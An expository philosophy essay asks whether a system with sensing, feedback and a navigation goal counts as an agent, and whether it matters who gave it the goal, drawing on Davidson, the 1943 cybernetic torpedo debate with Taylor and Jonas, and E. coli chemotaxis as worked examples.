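# Does sensing, feedback and a navigation goal make a system an agent, and does it matter who or what gave it the goal?

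## The argument and the terms it uses

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. This definition doesn't specify what counts as acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it, as the sea acts on a cliff, and agency is then virtually everywhere. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions. Between the sea and a person who decides to catch a train are many systems that sense their surroundings, respond to them and steer toward a destination, including some bacteria and driverless cars. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems are agents, and whether it matters that somebody built the destination into some of them, partly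 because they don't all mean the same thing by "agent".

Computer scientists often assume that a system with sensing, feedback and a navigation goal is an agent. Russell and Norvig's classic textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that the book never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents at all. A defence is not hard to construct, and the one below is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in several published works, but no single author presents the whole.

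### The argument, an objection and a reply

1. The system classifies its sensory input again and again.
2. Its outputs change its later inputs.
3. It steers toward a goal.
4. A system needs nothing more than this to be an agent.

It follows that the system is an agent. The closest published account is the online essay *Feedback is central to agency*, which suggests that an agent is a device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself. On this view, the device's behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, and the device pushes itself and the world toward a target configuration in a wide variety of environments.

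The obvious objection is that the goal came from somebody else. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside" and that even the most capable language model cannot set its own. Similarly, Simon (2020) argues in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* that robots cannot be moral agents because their morally charged decisions result only from their programming.

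A quick reply is that human beings did not choose their starting goals either. Natural selection gave us hunger, fear and attachment to our children, and parents and teachers added more. If a goal from outside could never make something an agent, no human would be an agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point when it describes the driving goal of every autonomous system as set by a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature".

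Assuming that humans are agents, the reply shows that an outside origin does not by itself disqualify a goal, but it does not show that all outside origins are alike. It also does not support premise 4, since defeating one objection to a claim does not establish the claim. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, for example, treats goals from programmers and goals from nature alike, yet denies that pursuing a given goal is enough for agency. It holds that agents also develop new goals along the way, as a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* objects on different grounds, holding that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing and that this goal is intrinsic to the organism in a way that no programmed task is. So there are two separate disputes, one about whether the loop is enough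 for agency and one about whether the goal's origin matters, and a person can take either side in each.

### What kind of loop?

The first three premises do not distinguish between several things that people call a loop. To a programmer, a loop is a set of instructions that a machine repeats. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs all day runs in a loop in this sense, but this is only repeated classification, because none of its verdicts affects the next photograph. A perception-action loop passes through the world, because sensing guides action and the action changes what the system senses next. In recurrence, activity inside the system feeds back into it, so its present state depends on its earlier states as well as on what it is sensing now.

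Premises 1 and 2 are not quite enough to describe a perception-action loop. *Feedback is central to agency* describes a car that must travel between two precisely known points along a precisely known path, so its engineers can program every turn beforehand. If we added a camera that only labels road signs, the car would classify its input repeatedly and its driving would change what the camera picks up, so both premises would hold. But the labels would not affect the steering, and a fallen branch would stop the car or put it off course for good. The argument also needs the classifications to guide the outputs. A charitable reading includes this condition, but much of the argument depends on it.

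A system can also have a feedback loop through the world without having a goal. A microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker picks up the sound the loudspeaker has just put out, and the resulting howl isn't directed at any target. Negative feedback adds a goal, because the gap between the present state and a target drives behaviour that shrinks the gap. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how one possible target rather than another came to matter or became active.

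The premises do not mention recurrence, which is different from a loop through the world. A machine that turns whenever its bumper touches something has such a loop but no recurrence, since it keeps no trace of the last bump. A recurrent network disconnected from every sensor has no loop through the world. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a related distinction between an external loop of perception, action and feedback and an internal loop in which beliefs evaluate and regulate one another even when no input arrives. It locates directedness toward goals in the internal loop. That loop is much richer than recurrence alone, which involves no beliefs, but premises 1 to 3 do not include it either, so they omit what matters to anyone who thinks initiative has to come from within.

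### Minimal, intentional and responsible agency

A simple robot vacuum cleaner drives until it meets a chair leg, turns, and drives on. A better model records the floor it has covered and heads for its charging dock when its battery runs low, even if somebody moves it across the room on the way. Is the better model an agent?

A system with sensing, feedback and a navigation goal is an agent in the weakest sense. Minimal agency requires only that a system act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. The system need not think, be conscious or bear responsibility. Following Russell and Norvig's scheme, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, list a plain vacuum cleaner as a simple reflex agent and one that remembers the floor as a model-based reflex agent. They prefer a more demanding notion, on which an agent must build a model of the world, use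 it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) sets out four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system such as a thermostat meets even these weak conditions depends on choices an observer makes, such as whether to count a robot vacuum's dock as part of the system or part of its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues, in an influential 2009 paper, use the phrase "minimal agency" more strictly. They require that the system maintain itself as a living thing does by its metabolism, which bacteria do and present-day machines do not. A claim that a machine has or lacks minimal agency therefore depends on which definition is being used.

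Intentional agency is agency in which states with content, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause and explain the behaviour. The vacuum cleaner is a doubtful case at best, because it is unclear whether it believes that the dock is in the hall and wants to get there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are right to ascribe such states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Knowing what the vacuum cleaner was designed for probably lets us predict its behaviour just as well. Most defenders of the standard account are realists, for whom the machine must actually have the right internal states with the right contents. A stored floor plan might be one such state, or it might be a pattern of charge that only the machine's engineers read as a plan.

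Responsible agency makes praise, blame and answerability appropriate, and nobody thinks the vacuum cleaner has it. If it drags a lamp off a table, we may blame the owner or the manufacturer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives one reason why: the kind of moral agency that matters to institutions requires that an agent can be dissuaded, and a vacuum cleaner can't be. Floridi and Sanders, whom the same work discusses, use the term differently and allow that a digital system can have moral agency without responsibility.

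The argument from the loop is therefore most plausible when its conclusion is weakest. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, make a similar point by distinguishing four ascending levels: a system may pursue a goal, switch between goals, generate goals, or determine its own acts as an agent. Premise 3 covers only the first level. They note that philosophical discussions of morality and free will typically assume the fourth.

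The social scientists Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people confer on one another and on things when holding them to account, not a property that an individual system has to any degree. They add that companies stand to gain from talk of "agentic" machines, because it can shift blame from the firm to the product. If they are right, premise 4 fails whatever the details of the loop, because no set of a system's own features could be enough to make it an agent. Their case is strongest for responsible agency. It is harder to see why a bacterium's pursuit of food would count as agency only if people treated it that way.

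### Davidson's account of action

Intentional agency is so prominent because of a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on action, calls possibly the most widespread and accepted theory of intentional action. Its main source is a paper that Donald Davidson published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson holds that whenever someone does something for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believe that the action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, a moral conviction or a passing whim. In his view, this attitude and belief together are the primary reason for the action and also its cause.

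Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gave him no reason to alert the prowler. So a reason explains an action only under some descriptions, and the content of the man's attitudes determines which ones.

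Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a map is about a town or a belief is about the weather. It is broader than intending to act. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner frightens the cat by reaching its dock. We say that it was heading for the dock and that it frightened the cat by accident. That description may be true of the machine itself if it has states that are about the dock. Otherwise, the distinction between what it was doing and what merely resulted exists only in the minds of its designers and owners. Much of the later dispute is about whether content can belong to a machine or only to the people who use it.

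Davidson also requires that the reason cause the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The reason must also cause the action in the right way, as Davidson showed with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding a second man on his rope. The climber believes that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not acted. Philosophers have tried since the 1970s to specify what "in the right way" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such deviant causal chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. Davidson came to doubt that anyone could state the conditions without using the notion of intention again.

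If Davidson's account is a theory of all agency, premise 4 is false, because a system could satisfy the first three premises without having any beliefs or desires. But the account can also be read as describing one central kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds that involve no representation of goals. Pacherie (2026) gives some support to this narrower reading, arguing in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms. Davidson's account cannot refute someone who claims only minimal agency for the vacuum cleaner, but it is an objection to anyone who then goes on to describe what the machine believes, wants or intends.

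### Consciousness and moral status

Agency is different from consciousness and moral status (mattering morally for one's own sake), though they are often discussed together because an adult human has all three. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but is not responsible for its actions. *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality* separates agency from awareness by holding that intentional acts do not require awareness, although voluntary acts require self-awareness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines agency purely by function, without reference to experience.

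Agency still bears on ethics. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports that some philosophers treat agency as a core component of moral status, though the usual view is that moral status requires consciousness, so only conscious agency would confer it. The paper regards minimal agency as a precursor of the mental capacities that people associate with moral status, but holds that it does not necessarily confer that status. Even if the argument from the loop is sound, it therefore leaves open whether we have any moral obligations to the vacuum cleaner.

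### Four ways in which design might differ from evolution

The reply about evolution and upbringing succeeds only if no difference between a designed goal and an evolved one affects whether a system is an agent, and at least four differences might.

- **An author with intentions.** An engineer has a purpose in mind before the system exists. Natural selection has no mind in which to hold one.
- **Continuing control.** A maker may keep the power to redirect, retrain or switch off what it has made.
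- **The kind of selection history.** Generations of survival and reproduction shaped the organism, while a machine may owe its goal to a line of code, a training process or a simulated form of breeding.
- **Stakes.** An organism that fails at its tasks may die. It is a further question whether anything is good or bad for a vacuum cleaner that never finds its dock.

These differences do not always occur together. A dog breeder is an author with intentions, but works by selection, and on animals that have plenty at stake. Upbringing has authors too, though the reply treats it as similar to evolution. Parents usually have purposes for their children and, for some years, a fair amount of control over them.

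## The target-seeking torpedo

A target-seeking torpedo steers toward the noise of a ship. A simple version has a microphone on each side of its nose and a rudder that turns it toward the louder side. Each turn changes what the microphones pick up, which guides the next turn. The torpedo therefore has a closed perception-action loop and a navigation goal. It has almost no memory, because the current difference in loudness is enough to set the rudder.

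Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave a torpedo of this kind as their example of an "intrinsically purposeful" machine. Many scientists of the time distrusted teleology, or explanation by purposes. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a very similar thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. But the 1943 paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and most later critics of the idea have argued against it.

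### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues consider only an object's inputs and outputs, and ignore how it is built. They define behaviour broadly, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then narrow it down in four steps.

An object's behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, since it only controls energy that remains outside it. A torpedo with its own motor is active because the motor drives it through the water, while the ship's noise only steers it.

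The paper calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when the torpedo hits the ship. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. When we decide to drink from a glass of water, we choose the purpose, not the sequence of muscle contractions that achieves it.

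Not every machine is purposeful in this sense. Roulette wheels are designed to move without purpose. A clock's maker has a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed toward any final condition. If the clock runs slow, nothing in it compares the hands with the right time. A modern clock that resets itself by a radio signal would be closer to the torpedo. A gun is often useful for hitting a target, but that isn't intrinsic to how it works, since it can just as well be fired at random and relies on a person to aim it. The paper calls the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because it aims itself after launch. "Intrinsically" here refers to how the machine works, regardless of who wanted the ship sunk.

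In the paper's sense, purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on, and the feedback has to be negative. A frog striking at a fly has no such feedback, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from its eye to its brain and on to its muscles. The paper also suggests that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which seems hard to reconcile with the frog example. Perhaps the claim is that some signal must arrive at some time, as when the frog sees the fly before it strikes.

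Finally, feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A torpedo that always turns toward the present noise is non-predictive, like the amoeba, but it would be predictive if it aimed ahead of a moving ship.

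The paper applies the same classification to people, and suggests that we may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction we can manage. It accepts that organisms and machines differ deeply in structure, but finds no difference in kind between their broad classes of behaviour.

### Steering by error

Suppose that the torpedo checks its direction at regular intervals. Its heading error, *e*, is the angle between the way it is pointing and the direction of the ship. At each check it turns back by *k* times the error, so the new error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. If the torpedo starts 40 degrees off, the result depends on *k*:

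| *k* | Error is multiplied by | Error after three corrections, in degrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20, 10, 5 | steady approach |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | immediate correction |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −20, 10, −5 | overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | −1 | −40, 40, −40 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −60, 90, −135 | swings more and more widely |

A minus sign means the torpedo is pointing to the other side of the ship. The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2.

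With *k* at 0.5, suppose a wave knocks the torpedo a further 30 degrees off course just after the third correction. The error is now 35 degrees. The next two corrections reduce it to 17.5 and then 8.75 degrees, whereas a torpedo with a fixed rudder would not correct it. The torpedo does not need a record of the wave, because the current error is all it has to correct.

With *k* at 2.5, each correction turns the torpedo in the right direction but much too far, and after three corrections it points more away from the ship than toward it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that fails this way while chasing a moving light. It overshoots, receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back, and swings wider each time until it misses. They attribute this to poor damping, which can make the feedback positive at some frequencies of oscillation.

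Delay can cause similar trouble even when the size of the correction is right. If *k* is 1 but the torpedo always acts on the previous reading, an error that has been 40 degrees for two readings goes to 0, −40, −40, 0, 40 and 40, and then repeats. Without the delay, one correction would have removed the error.

The paper compares these swings to the tremor of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Based on this likeness, which it calls vivid, the paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

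An analogy like this is a reason to look for the same mechanism in both cases, and the idea proved fruitful to test in physiology. It is weaker evidence that the torpedo has a purpose in the sense that the patient does. The patient can say that they were trying to drink, and they would have been trying to drink even if the tremor had a different cause. For the torpedo, our only evidence is how it moves and what we know about how it was built.

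### What counts as a final condition?

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor. Part of Taylor's criticism concerned the definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. He also noted that "correlation" was never defined, and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, goals are too easy to find. A clock that happens to run down at the moment its owner dies has reached a definite correlation in time with another event, but nobody would call that its goal.

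The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar complaint in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that if a goal is just a final condition, then death is the goal of life, since every life ends in death.

Rosenblueth and colleagues have a good answer, but it depends on their definition of feedback. At the end of the paper they restrict "teleological" to behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that we interpret as its purpose. The clock does not correct itself toward its owner's death. Living bodies generally don't correct themselves toward death either, and much of what they do helps prevent it, as when shivering restores a falling body temperature. So a goal is the state from which a system measures its error, not simply the state in which it ends up. This answer excludes both examples, but in giving it Rosenblueth and colleagues abandon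 the looser definition of purpose they began with.

A marble in a bowl also seems to seek a target, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it and rolls back if we push it aside. But Jonas observed that a message steers the torpedo, whereas a force would pull it. Gravity moves the marble directly. The ship's noise is far too weak to drag a torpedo through the water, and it affects the torpedo's course only because a mechanism inside uses the noise to control a rudder. This gives us a principled reason to separate the torpedo from the marble. It also raises the question of what makes the noise a message about a ship, and not just another cause acting on a microphone.

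### Goals that do not exist

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science, raised a problem for the feedback account in 1959. If the goal is an object whose signals direct the behaviour, no behaviour can be directed toward a missing object. Yet a person can search a drawer for a passport that they left at the airport. The search is purposeful, but no signal from the passport guides it.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, treats this as part of a broader problem about failure. The theories he discusses count a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is plastic, reaching an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, compensating for disturbances along the way. A falcon hunting in a field shows both. But Scheffler observed that we can ascribe goals on this basis only after watching similar behaviour succeed, and some systems rarely or never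 succeed. Tugby's example is the overshooting machine of 1943. If it always misses, it is unclear what distinguishes it from a machine with no goal.

Scheffler replied that if we drop the requirement that the system ever reach its goal, we have too many candidates for what the goal is. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching is equally consistent with wanting to catch a mouse and wanting to catch a bird. We could appeal to the cat's intention to settle the matter, but the theorists hoped to explain purpose in terms of mechanism and behaviour, and an intention is already a kind of purpose.

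A better reply is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, even if none ever does. Tugby regards this as the most obvious repair, but argues that the natural ways of stating it either face counterexamples or become empty. For example, the torpedo with *k* at 2.5 would keep missing however many ships we put in front of it, unless it started out pointing straight at one. We might say that it would hit them if it were working properly, but "properly" seems to mean "as its goal requires", and the goal is what we were trying to identify. Tugby suggests we at least consider whether goal-directedness is a real property of some complex systems that we cannot reduce to anything simpler.

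We can still learn a good deal by testing what a system would do in different situations. Suppose a ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, and the torpedo hits the noisemaker. We could run trials with a noisemaker and no ship, and with a ship whose engines are off. If the torpedo chases the noise every time and ignores the silent ship, that is evidence that it pursues loud noises rather than ships, even though it was designed to sink ships. The trials wouldn't rule out every other description, because "pursues loud noises" and "evens out the loudness at its two microphones" both fit all the results.

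The torpedo's engineers would say it made a mistake when it hit the noisemaker, but judged by what it pursues, it succeeded. For the torpedo itself to have been mistaken, it would need some state that was about the ship and misrepresented the noisemaker as one. The question of what could give a machine such a state comes up more directly with Searle's robot.

### Whose goal is it?

Jonas argued that when a machine misses its target, the goal it fails to achieve is ours. He asked his readers to imagine a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose is clearly the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. If a mechanism replaces the pilot and does the same steering, Jonas saw no reason to think that the purpose passes to the mechanism or to the torpedo as a whole.

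Rosenblueth and Wiener had used almost the same substitution to support the opposite conclusion. In a passage from their 1950 reply, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver.

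The two arguments are compatible up to a point. A single analysis might well describe how both cars follow every swerve of the man they are chasing, but it covers only the chase. A driver who recognised the man as his brother might brake, and a driver who heard a police siren might turn off the road. The mechanism would carry on unless somebody had built in those responses. A defender of the 1943 approach can reply that these are also differences in behaviour, so a wider set of tests would reveal them. That seems right, but it means that the chase alone was never enough to show that the two cars have the same kind of purpose.

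Taylor suspected that people cannot identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained, with some justification, that he had not said what he meant by purpose. Taylor replied that purposeful behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief, perhaps tacit, that the behaviour will help bring it about. This account handles the missing passport, since a person can want and look for something that is not there. It also anticipates the belief and desire in Davidson's theory of action by thirteen years. Neither account rules out the more modest claim that the machine has minimal agency.

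The 1950 reply contains a stronger argument against tying the goal to human purposes. According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Similarly, if a technician accidentally swapped the leads from the torpedo's two microphones, the torpedo would turn away from every ship and correct itself whenever it drifted back. It would steer away from noise as persistently as a normal torpedo steers toward it, though nobody intended this. A designer's intention is therefore not enough to determine what a machine pursues. Tugby adds that on theories of this kind the intention is not necessary either, because a system with the right organisation could come about by accident.

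Critics in Jonas's tradition can accept all of this and still deny that the goal belongs to the torpedo. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the dispute to an older use of "intrinsic". In that use, artefacts such as knives have extrinsic purposes, given by their makers or users, while organisms have intrinsic purposes because their own activity is directed toward their growth, survival and reproduction. So a purpose can be part of how the torpedo works and still be extrinsic. Nahas argues that cybernetics never made the distinction clear, and that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it.

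This objection to the argument from the loop risks being circular. If only agents can be the source of goals, we need to know what an agent is before we can decide whether the torpedo has a goal of its own. Nahas does give an independent definition of an agent, as a system that pursues a particular way of life through many coordinated activities over its life cycle. A torpedo that does one thing for a few minutes and then explodes has no way of life, but defenders of minimal agency would deny that agency requires one.

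### What Jonas thought a purpose requires

Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one. He held that sensing and movement are not enough for having a purpose, even when feedback connects them closely. In his account, animals also have emotions such as hunger and fear, which connect perception to action by making some of what they perceive matter to them.

Jonas thought that emotion comes from need, and need from metabolism. An organism has to keep replacing its own material or it ceases to exist. A torpedo exists whether it is running or sitting in a rack. It may use up its battery, but nothing it does at sea keeps it in existence, and if it succeeds it destroys itself. Jonas concluded that feedback might be necessary for purpose in living things but could never be sufficient.

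Jonas identifies something that the 1943 method was bound to miss, because it ignores how an object is built and what keeps it going. But it is harder to show that purpose depends on need. People care about chess problems and distant galaxies, and some give up their lives for a cause, so a person's purposes often have little to do with staying alive. Jonas could answer that only a being with needs could come to care about anything. That is a claim about where caring comes from, and he would need a further argument to show that a system without needs cannot pursue a goal in any sense. The more modest idea that self-maintenance gives an organism its first goals is easier to assess in a bacterium, whose steering loop is not much more complicated than the torpedo's.

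The torpedo has a reasonable claim to minimal agency, in the weaker sense of the term. Negative feedback explains how it gets back on course after a wave hits it, follows a ship that turns, and misses when its corrections are too strong. Feedback does not explain why the torpedo corrects toward one state rather than another, or establish whether the goal belongs to anyone besides the people who built and launched it. *The Things We Do* similarly argues that early cybernetics never made clear how a system represents a purpose or where the purpose comes from. It notes that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* includes "purpose" only in the entry for "purpose tremor", the condition of the patient who spills the water.

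## The swimming bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, finds food by chemotaxis, which is movement toward or away from chemicals. The loop that guides it is about as simple as the torpedo's, but it evolved, so nobody designed it or chose its target. It also belongs to a cell that must keep rebuilding itself to continue existing. We can therefore use the bacterium to ask whether being alive, or having no designer, adds anything to sensing, feedback and a navigation goal.

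### Running and tumbling

The cell swims with flagella, long filaments that motors rotate like propellers. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they push the cell along a roughly straight path, which biologists call a run. When motors switch to clockwise, the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a roughly random new direction.

*High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* followed 2,551 swimming cells and found that runs typically lasted 0.64 seconds and tumbles 0.19 seconds. The average turn was 57 degrees and the average speed 40 micrometres per second. Measurements from 1972 on the same strain gave 68 degrees and 14 micrometres per second. The newer study attributes the difference in speed to different growth or swimming media, and to the older microscope failing to keep up with the fastest cells. *Run-and-tumble dynamics of Escherichia coli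 is governed by its mechanical properties* warns that experimenters may define a tumble's angle and duration differently.

The bacterium can't turn toward food the way the torpedo turns toward the ship. It can only vary how long it swims before it tumbles, but it will still approach the food if its runs toward it last longer than its runs away. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1 second toward food and 0.6 seconds away from it. One run each way brings the cell 20 − 12 = 8 micrometres closer to the food. With two tumbles, this takes about 2 seconds, so the cell drifts toward the food at about 4 micrometres per second.

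### Four seconds of memory

To lengthen the right runs, the cell needs some sign of whether conditions are improving, so it compares the present with the past. If it compared its front with its rear instead, every direction would seem favourable, because a swimming cell always meets more molecules in front than behind.

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed this in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. They suddenly moved cells from one uniform concentration of an attractant to another, so there was no spatial gradient to detect. The cells tumbled when the concentration fell and swam unusually smoothly when it rose, so they must have kept some trace of the earlier concentration.

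In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, Segall, Block and Berg (1986) measured how far back this trace goes. They tethered *E. coli* cells and recorded their responses to brief pulses, steps, ramps and waves of stimulus. The cells weighted stimuli from the past second positively and those from the three seconds before it negatively, and responded to the difference.

An example with invented concentrations illustrates this comparison, assuming the cell weights all moments within each period equally. The cell swims across the gradient for three seconds at a concentration of 100. It then swims up the gradient for two seconds, and the concentration around it rises by 2 units per second. A chance tumble then sends it back down.

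| Second | Direction | Average concentration | Average over the previous three seconds | Difference | Next tumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up | 101 | 100 | +1 | less likely |
| 5 | up | 103 | 100.3 | +2.7 | much less likely |
| 6 | down | 103 | 101.3 | +1.7 | less likely |
| 7 | down | 101 | 102.3 | −1.3 | more likely |

In the sixth second the cell is already going the wrong way, but it is still more likely to keep going because it is comparing the current concentration with lower ones from earlier. By the seventh second the comparison has turned negative, and the cell soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction. A longer memory would smooth out more noise but delay this correction.

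Each tumble changes what the cell senses, which in turn affects when it next tumbles. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) stress in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that this feedback can keep the sensors working in a different range from their resting state. The bacterium thus has a closed perception-action loop and, unlike the simple torpedo, a working memory of the recent past.

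### How the cell adapts

The memory is chemical. *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* describes a pathway in which receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. CheA signals through a second protein, CheY, which makes the motors switch to clockwise more often. When an attractant binds to the receptors, it reduces CheA's activity, so the cell tumbles less.

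With nothing else in the pathway, a cell in rich surroundings would almost stop tumbling and could swim straight out of them. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. More tags bring CheA's activity back up. Because changing the number of tags takes a few seconds, that number reflects the concentration around the cell a little earlier. Segall and colleagues also tested mutants with defects in both enzymes. The mutants weighted the past second much as normal cells do, but made no short-term comparison, and after a small, sudden change in concentration they failed to adapt over periods of up to 12 seconds.

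Engineers call this kind of adaptation integral feedback. In a simple model, the amount of methylation, *m*, changes at the rate *k*(*a*₀ − *a*), where *a* is CheA's activity, *a*₀ is its resting level and *k* sets the speed. The methylation level is a running total of past gaps between actual and resting activity, and it stops changing only when activity is at its resting level. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that integral feedback explains why bacteria adapt to any constant environment.

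Suppose the resting activity is 10 and an attractant suddenly reduces it to 6. If methylation closes half the remaining gap each second, the activity rises to 8, then 9, then 9.5, and approaches 10. The tumbling rate then returns to normal even though the attractant is still there, and the cell can respond to the next change. The receptors also become less sensitive as the concentration rises. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, this makes the response depend on the proportional change, so the cell can navigate in both poor and rich surroundings.

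The target of this feedback is a level of activity inside the cell, not a place where there is food. The cell climbs the gradient only because the feedback lags. If methylation were instantaneous, the activity would never leave its resting level and the cell would wander at random. We can still ascribe a navigation goal to the bacterium from its behaviour, since it tends to climb from many starting points and resumes climbing if a current carries it off. But the goal isn't a setting in the mechanism, as the target temperature is in a thermostat.

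The bacterium is not an especially good navigator either. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that its signalling pathway encodes about a hundredth of the information that physics would allow, because the pathway itself is noisy. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) reports that an ideal cell would climb a gradient a few times faster. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) proposes a more favourable interpretation of the low efficiency, based on conditions in which climbing speed no longer depends on noise in the input. Either way, if the bacterium has a better claim to agency than the torpedo, that is not because it steers better.

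### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), the source of the stricter use of "minimal agency", Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for the difference in how a system is organised. They set out three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Their examples include a bacterium but no thermostat, though we can apply the conditions to both.

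A system has individuality if its own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer "the workplace", but only our interests group them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. The reactions inside a bacterium produce its membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together. A thermostat has a casing that somebody else made, and whether the heater counts as part of the system depends on what we want to explain.

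Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity, not just something outside forces push around. For Barandiaran and colleagues, this requires an agent to modulate its interaction with its surroundings, at least some of the time. They don't measure this by energy. A gliding bird spends little energy but controls where the wind takes it, so they are willing to count gliding as an action, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a soaring bird as passive. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it have nearly the same interaction with the air and gravity as they drop. The difference is that the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling. The bacterium modulates its interaction when its motors switch direction, and the thermostat seems to do so by opening and closing the heater's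 circuit.

Normativity requires a system to regulate its interaction with its environment by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but no such norm directs it, so it is not an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the result meets a norm that the kitten's body sets, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that finds no food eventually loses the organisation that makes it a bacterium. A thermostat's norm, by contrast, is the temperature the householder chose, and a cold room does not harm the thermostat.

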